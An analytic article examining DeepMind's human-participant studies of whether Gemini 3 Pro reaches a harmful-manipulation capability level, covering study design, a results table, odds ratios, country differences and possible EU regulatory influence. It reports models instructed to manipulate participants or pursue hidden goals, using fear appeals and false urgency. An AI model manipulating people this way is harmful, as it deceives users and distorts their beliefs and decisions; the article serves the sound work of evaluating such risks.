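For Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked to a model that had been told to win them over to a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flash cards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their views before and after, and then had a chance to sign a petition or donate to a related cause. The flash cards represent the baseline in the definition, a world without generative AI.

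Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the cards on most measures, but the two models didn't differ significantly. DeepMind concluded that the results were far below the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the level.

The sample was too small to detect a modest improvement between models. If about 210 people in each model's group started on the opposite side and about half of them changed their minds, the models would have to differ by almost ten percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. The verdict on the capability level compares the model with a world without generative AI, so it doesn't depend on the difference between models.

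Akbulut and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering each of the three domains in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read flash cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive them, and the rest talked to a model that was told to manipulate them. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

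The tasks involved small amounts of money. In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. In public policy, they discussed proposals such as police use of live facial recognition.

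The next table compares the flash cards with the model instructed to manipulate, using percentages calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted side | 31% → 49%* | 35% → 65%* | 46% → 55%* |
| Already leaned that way, and moved much further | 47% → 56%* | 17% → 49%* | 58% → 59% |
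| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 34% → 40%* | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Donated, invested or spent bonus money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62%* | 10% → 11% |

The study reports these effects as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. On public policy, the odds of switching sides were 2.1 times as high with the model as with the cards. Odds are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. When the share who switched rises from 31% to 49%, the odds roughly double, but the share grows by a little over half.

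The model changed beliefs more than behaviour, which matters because the definition requires both. It got many more people to switch sides on a policy, but had no significant effect on how many donated. Participants gave their final views straight after the conversation, so the results can't show whether the change lasted until, say, an election. Causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so evaluators have to judge how well a decision about a $3 bonus predicts what someone would do with their savings.

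The results also varied by country. Of the 24 pairwise comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro relied on British participants, so a similar study in India might have produced different results, though not necessarily more worrying ones.

The effect may not come mainly from manipulation. Another language model checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found them in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the other version. Yet the two versions' success rates did not differ significantly in nine of the 12 comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief. On borderline cases, the language model that checked for these techniques agreed with human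 raters only 57% of the time.

The tests therefore measure all persuasion, not just the manipulation that the level covers. This errs on the side of caution, since an honest but very convincing model would score highly. A bigger worry is that the tests leave out content for influence campaigns, as well as audio and video. King writes that DeepMind will next study audio, video, images and AI agents.

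DeepMind hasn't published its alert threshold, so it is hard for outsiders to know what result would reach it. Getting 18 more people in every 100 to switch sides on a policy looks fairly substantial, and the effects on finance were larger. If results like these are still far from the threshold, the company must either require much bigger changes or rely mainly on the severe-harm condition.

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This result is evidence more about the model's safeguards than about its abilities.

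Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against the manipulation level, compared with about five for weapons and two for cyberattacks. The report's account of its misuse safeguard tests covers weapons and cyberattacks but has no heading for manipulation. The missing heading suggests that DeepMind judged Argon to be below the manipulation level, since a model at that level would need a safety case showing that its safeguards work.

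### Did Europe's rules prompt the new level?

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, about ten weeks before version 3.0, and Google announced that month that it would sign. The Code lists four specified systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The November 2025 version of METR's sample framework uses the same four as its main categories.

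The timing and the identical name suggest that the Code influenced Google's choice. So does version 3.0, in which DeepMind promised to review whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the EU's term. DeepMind changed the term to "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1. The Argon report also has chapters on all four of the EU's risks, including one called "Loss of Control", although the framework's name for that domain is "ML R&D and Misalignment".

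But neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 mentions the Code, and DeepMind hasn't publicly given it as a reason. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new level builds on DeepMind's own research into how generative AI manipulates people, which began before the Code existed. The research could have supplied the level's content, and the Code could have affected when DeepMind added it. The Code also makes the domain harder to abandon, because a company that signs it has to assess manipulation risk even if its own framework has no level for it.
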